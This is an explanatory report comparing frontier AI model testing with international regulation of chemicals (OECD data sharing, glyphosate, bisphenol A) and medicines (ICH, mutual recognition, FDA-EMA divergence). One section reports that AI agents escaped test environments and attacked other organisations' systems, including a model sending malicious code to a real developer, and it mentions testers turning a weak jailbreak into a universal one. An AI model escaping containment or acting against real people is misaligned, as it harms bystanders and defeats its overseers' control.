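Test results for a closed model can depend heavily on which version the developer shares, even when the versions have the same weights. A tester with only the public Fable 5 would have found hacking abilities close to those of Opus 4.8, while a tester with access to Mythos 5 would have found the strongest hacking model Anthropic had made. Only the second finding would help a government prepare for someone removing the safeguards or stealing the weights.

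British testers used to have access to Anthropic's models before release. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, including versions never released to the public. Anthropic credited the American and British teams with automated tools that refined a weak jailbreak into a universal one, which the company then used to improve its safeguards. Testers who first see a model on release day can still find such a weakness, but only once the public has the model.

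This access became uncertain on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first, although American organisations had tested it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The British government replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week.

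Three weeks later, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The request covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. A senior official justified it by saying that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

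The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request, leaving the two companies free to share models with the institute again (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The White House and the companies did not immediately comment.

If only American agencies see a model before release, Britain has to rely on their findings or wait. Relying on them would be easier if CAISI published its results on American models and kept some distance from the White House. But the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), seems to be moving closer. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports a plan to transfer three senior officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and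 the National Cyber Director, whose office made the request about UK AISI.

Authorities with no access can only read what the developer publishes. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed the system card, a long technical report, that Anthropic issued with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* aims to assess how transparent and verifiable the system card is, and does not evaluate the models. Such a review can reveal a missing test or an unsupported claim, but it cannot produce a separate measurement to compare with the developer's.

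### Agents that left their test environments

Testing has itself caused incidents that authorities now have to investigate. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. UK AISI then reported a related problem in one of its own hacking tests, in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, a real software developer received a malicious code change and refused it. The institute found no resulting harm and has so far searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar cases. It said its test conditions did not reflect the commercial use of Mythos 5.

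The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026 over their incidents, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December that Reuters relayed. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Since August the AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers.

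ITPro has reported that misconfigurations at Irregular, an outside testing firm, led to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It still has to be established whether the incidents were due to the models, the tests or both. If an engineer mistakenly leaves a route to the internet open and an agent uses it to attack a stranger's computer, the developer still needs to know what the agent did. Network logs and transcripts should show how much the model and the test each contributed.

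The AI Act exempts some research and development, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think this exemption covers internal testing. If they are right, the Commission could establish exactly what the agents did and still have no power to penalise the companies for it.

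## Shared test data and separate verdicts on chemicals

No agreement obliges British and American officials to accept each other's tests of AI models. Chemical regulators have had such an agreement since 1981. If a company tests a pesticide properly in Germany, authorities in Japan and the United States must accept the results. This *mutual acceptance of data* has ended a great deal of repeat testing, but two European authorities have still set safe doses for the same chemical that differ by a factor of a thousand.

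### From a laboratory in one country to a regulator in another

The agreement comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires member countries to accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed the OECD's Test Guidelines and its principles of Good Laboratory Practice.

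A *test guideline* is a detailed method for one kind of test. The OECD has more than 160, covering a chemical's physical properties, its effects on health and its behaviour in the environment, and it has amended the collection almost every year. The guideline for cancer studies in rats requires at least 50 males and 50 females in each of four groups, one of which receives none of the chemical. Each study therefore uses at least 400 rats, and it lasts two years.

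*Good Laboratory Practice* (GLP) covers how a laboratory organises and records its work. American officials wrote the first such rules in the 1970s, after inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large contract laboratory, had fabricated safety results. Under the OECD's version, one named study director is responsible for each study and approves a written plan before it starts. Staff record every departure from the plan and keep the raw data, and a quality assurance team that takes no part in the study checks that they do. An inspector can reconstruct years later what happened to each test animal. GLP does not ensure that a study is well designed, so a laboratory can document an experiment perfectly and still look for the wrong kind of harm.

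A regulator in Tokyo cannot inspect every laboratory in Europe, so the OECD added a system of national monitoring in 1989. Each country has to inspect its laboratories and audit their studies, and other members only have to accept data from countries that do this, according to the Government of Canada. The monitoring authorities also review one another, with teams from other countries watching them carry out inspections. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997, and those that have joined include Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore and South Africa.

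The duty to accept data only requires a regulator to use the foreign study in its assessment instead of asking the company to repeat it. The OECD's slogan for this is "tested once, accepted for assessment everywhere". Each government still decides which tests it requires, and the OECD describes interpreting the results as the receiving country's prerogative, so regulators can reach different verdicts from the same study.

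### How laboratories validate a test

Before the OECD adopts a new test, its members want evidence that different laboratories can reproduce its results. The developers first write a protocol and repeat the test in their own laboratory. Other laboratories then try it using only the written protocol. Several of them test the same substances, some labelled only with a code so that staff do not know what they are handling. The organisers compare the results with what scientists already know about each substance. National experts review the evidence and a draft guideline before the members approve it.

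The uterotrophic test, which detects chemicals that act like the hormone oestrogen, went through this process. Technicians give a chemical to young female rats, or to adult females without ovaries, for at least three days and then weigh the uterus, because oestrogen makes it grow. In the first phase, all 19 laboratories detected a strong synthetic oestrogen. In the second, they tested prescribed doses of five much weaker substances, including bisphenol A, an ingredient of hard plastics. The laboratories agreed well on how the response rose with the dose, although they used different rat strains, feed and cages.

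The OECD adopted the guideline in 2007, after most of a decade of work. Regulators can therefore trust a guideline test to produce similar results elsewhere, but it tends to cover kinds of harm that scientists knew about many years earlier.

### What the system saves

In 2019 the OECD estimated the savings at more than 309 million euros a year, about twice its 2010 estimate. The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* attributes most of this to tests that companies do not have to repeat. The OECD estimates how many tests companies would otherwise have repeated for each additional market, and their cost. It then adds the savings from work that governments share and subtracts the cost of running the programme.

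The result depends heavily on what regulators would have done without the agreement. Suppose a company spends 2 million euros on tests and sells its product in four countries. If the other three would each have demanded new tests, the agreement saves 6 million euros. If two of them would have accepted the foreign results anyway, it saves 2 million. Nobody can observe what the regulators would have done, so the total is best taken as a rough indication of scale. The total also covers more than mutual acceptance. The OECD credits the whole sum to that system in one description, but in another it includes its guidelines and "other OECD tools".

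The OECD's *Animal welfare* page gives the number of animals saved every year only as "thousands." That is easy to believe, since avoiding ten repeat rat cancer studies would save 4,000 rats.

### Four assessments of glyphosate

Glyphosate is the weedkiller that Monsanto, now part of Bayer, first sold as Roundup in 1974. Whether it causes cancer is the best-known dispute in chemical regulation. The usual explanation for the disagreement is that the authorities answered different questions. A *hazard* is a capacity to cause harm at some dose, while *risk* is the likelihood of harm at the doses people actually receive. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, assesses hazards. It puts glyphosate in the same category as red meat and night-shift work. The category reflects the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how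 many cancers it causes.

| Authority | What it asked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Can glyphosate cause cancer? | Probably carcinogenic |
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 2015 | Is the pure substance a cancer hazard, and what daily dose is safe? | Unlikely to be a cancer hazard; 0.5 mg per kg of body weight is safe |
| Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues, 2016 | Do residues in food pose a risk? | Unlikely to pose a cancer risk through diet; up to 1 mg per kg is safe |
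| US EPA, 2020 | Does the pesticide cause cancer in people who use it or eat residues? | Not likely to be carcinogenic |

The conclusions of IARC and the joint meeting, a panel of experts convened by two United Nations agencies, are compatible because IARC assessed hazard and the joint meeting assessed risk. A substance can be capable of causing cancer without posing a noticeable risk in food. But EFSA also assessed hazard and reached the opposite conclusion from IARC, so those two bodies disagreed about a fact.

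IARC uses only publicly available studies, whereas the regulators also had full reports of unpublished studies that manufacturers had commissioned in order to sell glyphosate products. The EPA counted 15 usable animal cancer studies, compared with 8 in IARC's review. EFSA concentrated on pure glyphosate, while IARC also considered products such as Roundup, which contain detergents that help the chemical enter leaves and can be more toxic than glyphosate itself. Farm workers are exposed to the product, so the pure substance may be a poor guide to their risk. It is a better guide for someone eating bread with traces of glyphosate.

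Even when IARC and EFSA had the same data, they analysed it differently. In one mouse study, 1, 0, 1 and 3 males developed kidney tumours in groups of about 50, ordered from no glyphosate to the highest dose. IARC's working group tested for a trend across all four groups. If glyphosate had no effect, a trend this steep would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time, which scientists usually call significant. The difference between the highest-dose group and the untreated group alone, 3 tumours against 1, would occur by chance about 32 per cent of the time, which is not significant. EFSA gave more weight to comparisons between two groups, to the lack of consistent results in other studies and to the very high doses involved. Repeating the study would not settle which test to prefer, though a much larger study might make the choice unimportant.

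Many regulators agree with EFSA and the EPA. Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* lists those of Canada, Australia and Japan among them. This agreement is one result of sharing data, but it is weaker evidence than the number of agencies suggests, because they relied largely on the same company studies.

Courts have not always deferred to the EPA. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit set aside the agency's 2020 conclusions on human health, partly because the EPA had not followed its own guidelines for judging cancer evidence. The agency withdrew the rest of that decision but said its finding on cancer had not changed.

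### American juries and *Monsanto v. Durnell*

American users of Roundup who developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, sued Monsanto. Juries in these cases decide whether the product more likely than not caused one person's illness. About a dozen found that it had, according to the law professor Michael Herz in *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Monsanto has settled more than 100,000 claims for about $11 billion. Other juries sided with the company. Before a trial in autumn 2026, Bayer counted favourable outcomes in 17 of the last 25 trials, according to *Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms* (Claims Journal, 2026). Since juries differed over much the same science, no single verdict is good evidence about glyphosate.

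John Durnell, one of the successful plaintiffs, had used Roundup for about twenty years. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because Monsanto had not warned of cancer on the label. The federal pesticide statute forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. On 25 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that this provision barred Durnell's claim. The EPA had approved a label without a cancer warning and Monsanto could not lawfully change it, so a state jury could not require a different one.

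Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out that the EPA had repeatedly re-evaluated glyphosate over more than 35 years and found it unlikely to cause cancer. Atlantic Legal Foundation, which supports the ruling, quotes the passage in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). The justices decided that a jury may not contradict that finding when deciding what a label should say, but they did not examine whether the finding is correct. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought that the EPA's approval was a judgement that might be wrong, and that a state court should be free to find a label inadequate under a standard that matches the federal one.

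Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling applies. Hjelmaas expects makers of other federally approved products to invoke it, whereas Herz thinks it affects only pesticide labels. The ruling left other kinds of claims against Monsanto open. In October a St. Louis jury unanimously rejected one such claim, brought by three women who argued that Roundup was defectively designed.

On 20 November a Missouri judge approved a settlement under which Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over about two decades to resolve claims that its weed killer Roundup causes cancer (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer*). Average payments range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on exposure, age and the severity of the illness. The decision can be appealed. Bayer still denies that Roundup causes cancer, and has removed glyphosate from its new products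 for home gardens.

### A thousandfold gap over bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) goes into hard clear plastics and the linings of food cans, and small amounts pass into food. It can imitate oestrogen. Regulators express the safe amount as a *tolerable daily intake*, the quantity that a person can take in every day for life without a health risk. They start from a dose that causes a small effect in animals, convert it to an equivalent human dose and divide by a safety margin, the uncertainty factor:

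tolerable daily intake = animal dose × conversion factor / uncertainty factor

In April 2023 EFSA cut its value from 4,000 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight to 0.2. The same year Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) set its own at 200.

In *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023), EFSA's panel relied on an experiment in which researchers gave pregnant mice BPA in their drinking water. The offspring had more Th17 cells, immune cells that help fight fungi and take part in inflammation. In female offspring, they made up about 1.2 per cent of the cells measured in the untreated group, 2.1 per cent at the middle dose and 3.2 per cent at the highest. From these results, allowing for statistical error, EFSA estimated that a dose of 530 nanograms could raise the number of Th17 cells by 40 per cent.

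Mice clear BPA from their blood much faster than people do, so EFSA multiplied the mouse dose by 0.0155. It then divided the result by 50, which included an extra factor of two because its panel estimated a 57 to 73 per cent probability that some other effect begins at a still lower dose.

BfR started from a different effect, reduced sperm counts in adult rats, with a dose of 26,000 nanograms. The table applies EFSA's steps and conversion factors to both effects.

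| Step | Immune cells in mice | Sperm counts in rats |
|---|---|---|
| Animal dose (nanograms per kg per day) | 530 | 26,000 |
| Conversion factor | 0.0155 | 0.1656 |
| Equivalent human dose | 8.2 | 4,306 |
| Divided by 50 | 0.16, rounded to 0.2 | 86 |

EFSA's method gives 86 when applied to the sperm counts, or 172 without the extra factor of two. Both are close to the 200 that BfR reached with its own statistical treatment of uncertainty. The choice of effect and animal therefore accounts for a factor of roughly 500 in the thousandfold difference.

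BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* gives several reasons for rejecting EFSA's choice. The mice with extra Th17 cells showed no signs of illness, and nobody knows whether the cells cause disease or merely accompany it. The mice lived in polycarbonate cages, which can release BPA, so the dose they received is unclear. BfR also objects to the conversion factor of 0.0155, because the underlying study measured blood levels in one or two animals for only an hour after dosing. It estimates that this factor alone made EFSA's value 10 to 100 times too low.

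A large US government study gave rats BPA for their whole lives, at doses of up to 25 million nanograms, and found no harmful immune effects. EFSA also had this study, but judged that several related immune measures in animals pointed the same way and that Th17 cells play a central part in inflammation and autoimmune disease. BfR's case against the mouse experiment is strong, because two successive steps of the calculation used weak data. It does not prove that 200 nanograms is safe, because BfR also relied on incomplete data when it judged immune harm unlikely at that dose.

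When EFSA and another EU agency cannot resolve a scientific dispute, EU law requires them to publish a joint document setting out the contested points and the uncertainties in the data. EFSA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) met in November 2022 and published one after failing to agree on BPA. EFSA and BfR did the same. Outsiders can therefore trace the disagreement to particular choices, which they often cannot do when two AI testers disagree.

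The gap between the two limits mattered for policy. BfR estimated adults' daily intake at 130 to 410 nanograms, using food data from 2008 to 2012 that probably overstate it. That is at least 650 times EFSA's limit but no more than about twice BfR's. Under EFSA's limit, almost any contact between BPA and food is too much, while modest reductions could perhaps be enough to meet BfR's. The EU chose a ban. *EU zabranjuje BPA u ambalaži za hranu* (2026), a Deutsche Welle article, reports that it has applied to food packaging since July 2026. Further products follow from 2027, according to az-online's *EU beschließt drastisches Verbot*. The ban also applies in Germany, even though BfR's limit is higher than EFSA's. In Britain, the government's Committee on Toxicity decided to use BfR's value for the time being (COT, 2024).

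### Whose studies count

Mutual acceptance of test data has ended much of the repeat testing among its members. It has not given them common safe doses, and its founders did not intend it to. Critics make the more serious complaint that the data rules bias the evidence in industry's favour.

Companies pay for most guideline studies because they need them to sell their products. University scientists seldom work under GLP, which is expensive, and often measure effects that no guideline covers. Many regulators grade studies by a scheme that toxicologists at the chemical company BASF published in 1997. Its top grade goes mainly to guideline studies, preferably ones done under GLP, which puts academic findings at a disadvantage. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* defends EFSA's value and praises the agency for including both guideline and other studies.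 In April 2024 dozens of European and American scientists backed the value and criticised BfR and the US Food and Drug Administration for resisting it, according to AgencyIQ's *EFSA's novel BPA assessment approach defended amid national regulatory dissent*.

Industry does influence some published research. In 2025 a toxicology journal retracted a much-cited 2000 review that had found glyphosate safe, because of evidence that Monsanto employees had helped write it without disclosing it. GLP would not have prevented this, since it governs laboratory work, not the articles that summarise it.

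Governments have agreed to accept guideline studies, but not to prefer them over other studies. In its 2023 decision on bisphenol A (BPA), for example, EFSA gave the most weight to an academic mouse experiment from outside the shared data system. The large rat study that found no immune harm was also publicly funded, so the dispute over BPA does not divide neatly into industry and independent science. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024), from a German research commission, objects to faults in the mouse experiment that would matter whoever had paid for it. The raw data are not available, the feed may have contained plant oestrogens, and nobody has independently confirmed the result.

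Greater openness would address part of the complaint. In 2019 an EU court ordered EFSA to release unpublished cancer studies on glyphosate. Since 2021, companies and laboratories have had to notify EFSA of the studies they commission for an application, which makes it harder to leave out an unfavorable study unnoticed.

Leist and colleagues also propose letting agencies commission a decisive experiment when the evidence conflicts, which most European regulators currently cannot do. For BPA, that would mean repeating the mouse experiment with higher doses and checking whether the animals become ill. But no test guideline covers Th17 cells, so other governments would not be obliged to accept the result.

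## Common dossiers, shared inspections and separate approvals of medicines

Medicines regulators share more of their work than chemical regulators do. They accept test data from abroad, read applications in a common format, rely on one another's factory inspections and sometimes base an approval on a foreign agency's assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) still decide separately on each new medicine, and they usually agree.

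### One dossier for many regulators

Before selling a new medicine, a company has to show that the medicine works, that its benefits outweigh its harms and that the factory can make every batch alike. In the 1980s, American, European and Japanese rules on the supporting studies differed so much that companies often repeated studies for each market. In 1990, regulators and drug companies from the three regions set up what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) so that one set of studies could serve every member. It had issued more than 50 guidelines by 2017, according to VNRAS's *Introduction to ICH Website* (2017). One covers how to conduct clinical trials and protect the people in them. Under another, on statistics, companies should name a trial's main measure of success before they see the results.

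A working group of experts from regulators and industry agrees on a draft. The regulators then consult on it in their jurisdictions, adopt a final text and write it into their own rules. In May 2025, for example, ICH's members endorsed a draft of *The Common Technical Document for the Registration of Pharmaceuticals for Human Use* (2025), which revises the rules for describing a medicine's quality, and sent it out for consultation.

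Companies present their evidence in a format called the Common Technical Document. Module 2 summarises the evidence, Module 3 describes how the company makes and tests the medicine, Module 4 contains the laboratory and animal studies, and Module 5 contains the trials in people. ICH's *Organisation of The Common Technical Document* puts regional paperwork, such as application forms, in Module 1, which is outside the common part. EMA expects the format to save companies significant time and money (*Common technical document for the registration of pharmaceuticals for human use*).

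Two dossiers with the same headings can contain different numbers. Elsallab and colleagues compared trials that companies had submitted to both the FDA and the EMA, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. In 13 of 19 trials, the two agencies had received different results for the trial's endpoints, and in six the difference was more than 10 per cent. Timing explains some of these differences, because a company that applies in the United States in January and in Europe in June has five more months of patient data for the second application.

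### Inspecting each other's factories

Regulators also inspect medicine factories to check that they follow *good manufacturing practice* (GMP), the rules on cleanliness, equipment, testing and records. Under *mutual recognition*, an authority accepts another country's inspections as equal to its own.

The European Union and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 but never fully implemented the part on medicines, according to EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). They revised it in 2017, after each side had examined how the other inspects. The EU had only the FDA to assess and accepted it in June 2017, while the FDA had to assess the inspectorates of all 28 member states. From 2014, FDA staff observed the audits that EU inspectorates carry out on one another. They also reviewed national laws, procedures and inspection reports.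 The FDA accepted the first group of countries, including France, Italy and Spain, in November 2017. It accepted Germany in June 2019 and the last country, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019.

Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reports that the FDA's assessments took five years. They ended 21 years after the original agreement. Veterinary medicines needed a further round, which took three years and ended in May 2026.

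Neither the EU nor the US now routinely repeats inspections that the other has carried out on its own territory. In *EU and US reach milestone in mutual recognition of medicines manufacturers inspections*, the Belgian regulator FAMHP expected this to free resources. Importers also save work. European law used to require them to retest every batch of medicine from the United States, but they can now skip this if the batch was made and tested there. A qualified person in the EU must still certify and release each batch, as Fimea's *The EU and the USA reach a milestone on the mutual recognition* (2019) notes.

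Since October 2025, European authorities may also rely on FDA inspections in other countries, such as India or China. They decide case by case and may postpone their own inspection. The agreement still leaves out vaccines and medicines made from human plasma, though the two sides may add them later. It excludes human blood, tissues and organs altogether. Each side may still inspect any factory in the other's territory.

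A looser arrangement, the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), covers many more countries. Its more than 50 member authorities use a common guide to good manufacturing practice and train inspectors together. An authority applying to join must show that its laws and inspections meet the scheme's standard, and members later reassess one another. The FDA applied in 2005 and joined in 2011. Members do not have to accept one another's inspections, but inspectors in Switzerland and Malaysia, for example, check factories against much the same guide.

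### Relying on a foreign assessment

Inspectors check a factory against a standard that both sides share. Assessors of a new medicine must judge whether its benefits outweigh its harms, and few governments will hand that judgement to another country. Many instead use *reliance*, giving weight to a foreign authority's assessment but making the final decision themselves.

Since January 2024, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has run an International Recognition Procedure for medicines already approved by regulators in Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland or the United States. The company submits the foreign regulator's assessment reports and lists any differences between the dossier that regulator reviewed and the one submitted to the MHRA. The MHRA then carries out a targeted assessment and can reject the application if it finds the evidence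 too weak.

Simple cases take 60 days and the rest take 110, compared with 210 on the standard British timetable. The 110-day group includes medicines with a new kind of active substance, those the foreign regulator approved only conditionally, and those whose manufacturing process has changed substantially. The first medicine approved through the procedure was Amgen's Xgeva, which slows bone damage from cancer (Eglovitch, 2024, *UK's MHRA approves first drug under international recognition procedure*).

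Project Orbis, which the FDA started in May 2019, lets several regulators review the same cancer drug at the same time. FDA's *Project Orbis* lists Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland as partners. The company signs a letter for each agency so that the agencies can share its confidential data. Assessors discuss the application together, but each agency makes its own decision under its own law. For the first drug, a treatment for cancer of the womb lining, the United States gave an accelerated approval, Canada a conditional one and Australia a provisional one, according to FDA's *Project Orbis Frequently Asked Questions*. An FDA official has said that the agency does its entire review as usual and does not outsource work to its partners. Companies have submitted more than 500 applications across the participating countries, according to Citeline's *Project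 Orbis, 'Cluster' Calls Validate Global Regulators’ Drug Application Concerns*.

The World Health Organization (WHO) encourages reliance everywhere, including in countries that cannot afford a full assessment of every medicine. Its *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) advises regulators to use other agencies' work where they can and to spend their own effort on tasks that foreign agencies cannot do for them, such as monitoring side effects among local patients and supervising local factories. WHO's draft *Good reliance practices* lists sovereignty of decision-making among the principles, so a regulator that relies on a foreign assessment is still responsible for the result.

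### How often the FDA and the EMA agree

In 2019 Kashoki and colleagues, officials at the FDA and the EMA, compared the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications for new medicines between 2014 and 2016. The agencies' first decisions matched in 91 per cent of cases. After companies resubmitted applications or asked the agencies to reconsider, the figure rose to 98 per cent, according to a summary co-written by Paquet.

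Brennan's *EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (2019) describes the exceptions. In eight cases the FDA at first declined a medicine that the EMA approved, but later approved it. In another case the EMA at first declined a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, but later approved it. The only two lasting differences were corifollitropin alfa, a fertility treatment, and ataluren, for a muscle-wasting disease, which the EMA approved and the FDA did not.

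Some of the early disagreement came from procedure. When the EMA's assessors find a gap in the evidence, they can pause the review and ask the company to fill it. The FDA more often refuses approval and lets the company apply again. For most of the medicines that the FDA approved on the second attempt, the company had added the same data that the EMA had already received during its first review. The two agencies had also raised very similar scientific objections.

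Real differences arose most often because the agencies drew different conclusions about whether, or how well, the medicine worked. The next most common reason, according to the EMA, was different clinical data. Companies usually applied to the FDA first, so the EMA often saw extra trials or longer follow-up. In those cases it was more likely to give a standard approval where the FDA had given an accelerated one. Less often, the agencies differed over the manufacturing process or the integrity of the data.

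Kashoki and colleagues worked for the two agencies, which have an interest in showing that they agree, but they took most of their information from published reviews that anyone can check. A bigger concern is that they counted only medicines that companies had submitted to both agencies.

Wider counts give much lower figures. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, found 347 new medicines that both agencies approved between 2013 and 2023, 185 that only the FDA approved and 42 that only the EMA approved. Only about 60 per cent had both approvals. But the FDA-only group included 43 medicines from 2023, by far the most of any year, and some of those had probably not yet completed a European review.

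Most of the remaining gap comes from companies that never applied in Europe. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* (Ding, Hopkins and Martin, 2026) followed 814 FDA approvals of treatments for rare diseases between 2011 and 2023. By the end of that period, the EMA had not authorised 271 of them. It had refused only nine, and companies had withdrawn 11 applications during the review. Another 30 gained authorisation by September 2025. By eliminating other explanations, Ding and colleagues concluded that companies had never submitted most of the rest, perhaps for commercial reasons. Some companies may not have applied because they expected a refusal, so the nine refusals are a minimum estimate of how often the EMA would have disagreed with the FDA.

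The agencies also agree less often when the evidence is at an early stage. Both have schemes that give promising medicines extra support during development. When companies applied to both, the agencies reached different decisions on 58 applications, or 38.4 per cent, according to RAPS. They usually had the same data but interpreted it differently, or had different rules for admission.

Kim, Urushihara and colleagues (2026), in *FDA first to global follow-on*, looked at 36 uses of new cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, before any other agency, between 2019 and 2023. By January 2025 the EMA had approved 28 of them, Australia 20 and Japan 15. Nearly all the trials behind the FDA approvals had fewer than 200 patients, and most had no comparison group. The agencies generally accepted the same measure of success, usually the share of patients whose tumours shrank, but differed in which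 patients they counted and how long they waited. The EMA's data ended a median of 136 days later than the FDA's. Japan's regulator based its decisions on analyses of Japanese patients and used its standard approval route in 14 of 15 cases.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two trials with the same design and more than 3,000 patients in all, but stopped both in March 2019 after an interim analysis predicted failure. After adding the remaining data, the company reported that in one trial patients on the high dose declined about 22 per cent more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit.

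The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021 against the advice of its outside advisers. It used the accelerated route, which allows approval based on a drug's effect on a biological marker, in this case a reduction in amyloid, if that effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

In December 2021 the EMA's committee for human medicines recommended refusing authorisation for aducanumab. According to EMA, the committee accepted that the drug reduces amyloid but considered the link with clinical improvement unproven and the results of the two trials conflicting. Brain scans of some patients also showed signs of swelling or bleeding, and the committee doubted that ordinary clinics could monitor these properly. DW's *EMA rejects Alzheimer's drug aducanumab* (2021) reported that the drug was already available to patients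 in the United States. Biogen asked for a re-examination, but the committee indicated that the data would not support a positive opinion, according to Alzheimer Europe's *Biogen announces withdrawal of marketing authorisation application for aducanumab* (2022). Biogen withdrew the application in April 2022. BioPharma-Reporter's *Biogen withdraws EU marketing application for Aduhelm* (2022) describes the evidence submitted in support of it.

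The two agencies disagreed mainly about whether aducanumab slows the disease. Both accepted that it lowers amyloid, and neither could reconcile the results of the two trials. They also required different degrees of proof. American law let the FDA act on a marker that was reasonably likely to predict benefit, whereas the European committee wanted the benefit itself to be established. Better evidence could have settled the dispute, but Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and abandoned the confirmatory trial. Later trials of similar antibodies, including lecanemab, found a modest slowing of decline. These results make the FDA's assumption about amyloid look more reasonable, but they do not show that aducanumab works.

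### Lecanemab

Lecanemab, which Eisai and Biogen sell as Leqembi, also removes amyloid, and its main trial gave a clearer result. Researchers followed 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's for 18 months and measured their symptoms on a scale from 0 to 18, where higher is worse. Scores rose by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo. Decline was about 27 per cent slower on the drug, but the difference of 0.45 points is a fortieth of the scale.

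In July 2023 the FDA gave lecanemab full approval after concluding that the trial had verified a clinical benefit. Its advisers had backed the drug unanimously and were mainly concerned about safety, according to Alzforum's *FDA Grants Traditional Approval to Leqembi*. The label includes a boxed warning about ARIA, the swelling and small bleeds that brain scans show in some patients on these drugs.

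A year later the EMA's committee recommended refusal. It did not dispute the trial's result, but judged the difference too small to make up for the risk of serious side effects, which included large bleeds that put some patients in hospital (EMA, 2024). The risk was highest in people with two copies of ApoE4, a gene variant that also makes Alzheimer's more likely.

Eisai asked for a re-examination and proposed to exclude people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant. It ran no new trial but reanalysed the old one without the 274 participants in that group.

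| | All patients | No more than one copy of ApoE4 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the trial | 1,795 | 1,521 |
| Worsening on lecanemab (points) | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Worsening on placebo (points) | 1.66 | 1.75 |
| Difference | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Fluid in the brain, on lecanemab | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Small bleeds in the brain, on lecanemab | 16.9% | 12.9% |

In the smaller group, 1.3 per cent of patients on placebo had fluid in the brain and 6.8 per cent had small bleeds, so some of these events would have happened anyway.

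The table also gives a rough idea of what happened to the people Eisai left out. If half of the 274 received lecanemab, about a third of that half must have had fluid in the brain to raise the overall rate from 8.9 to 12.6 per cent. Similar arithmetic puts the average benefit for the people left out close to zero, but the group is too small to give a reliable answer and the published averages do not combine exactly.

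In November 2024 the committee recommended approval for people with no more than one copy. The conditions EMA lists include brain scans before treatment and before the fifth, seventh and fourteenth doses, a controlled access programme and an EU-wide registry of patients. The European Commission, which makes the final decision, asked the committee to consider newer safety information. The committee kept its opinion in February 2025, and the Commission authorised the drug that April.

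Britain had already approved lecanemab with the same genetic limit. The American approval covers patients regardless of ApoE4 status, but Fierce Pharma's *EMA changes tune, endorses Eisai and Biogen's Leqembi in restricted Alzheimer's population* reports that many American doctors choose not to give the drug to people with two copies of ApoE4.

The dispute over lecanemab was about the balance of benefit and risk. The FDA and the EMA relied on the same trial and accepted the same average effect. The FDA thought half a point on the scale was worth the danger for all these patients, while the EMA thought so only for those at lower risk. A larger trial would measure the benefit and risk more precisely, but no trial can determine whether a slightly slower decline justifies a given risk of a brain bleed.

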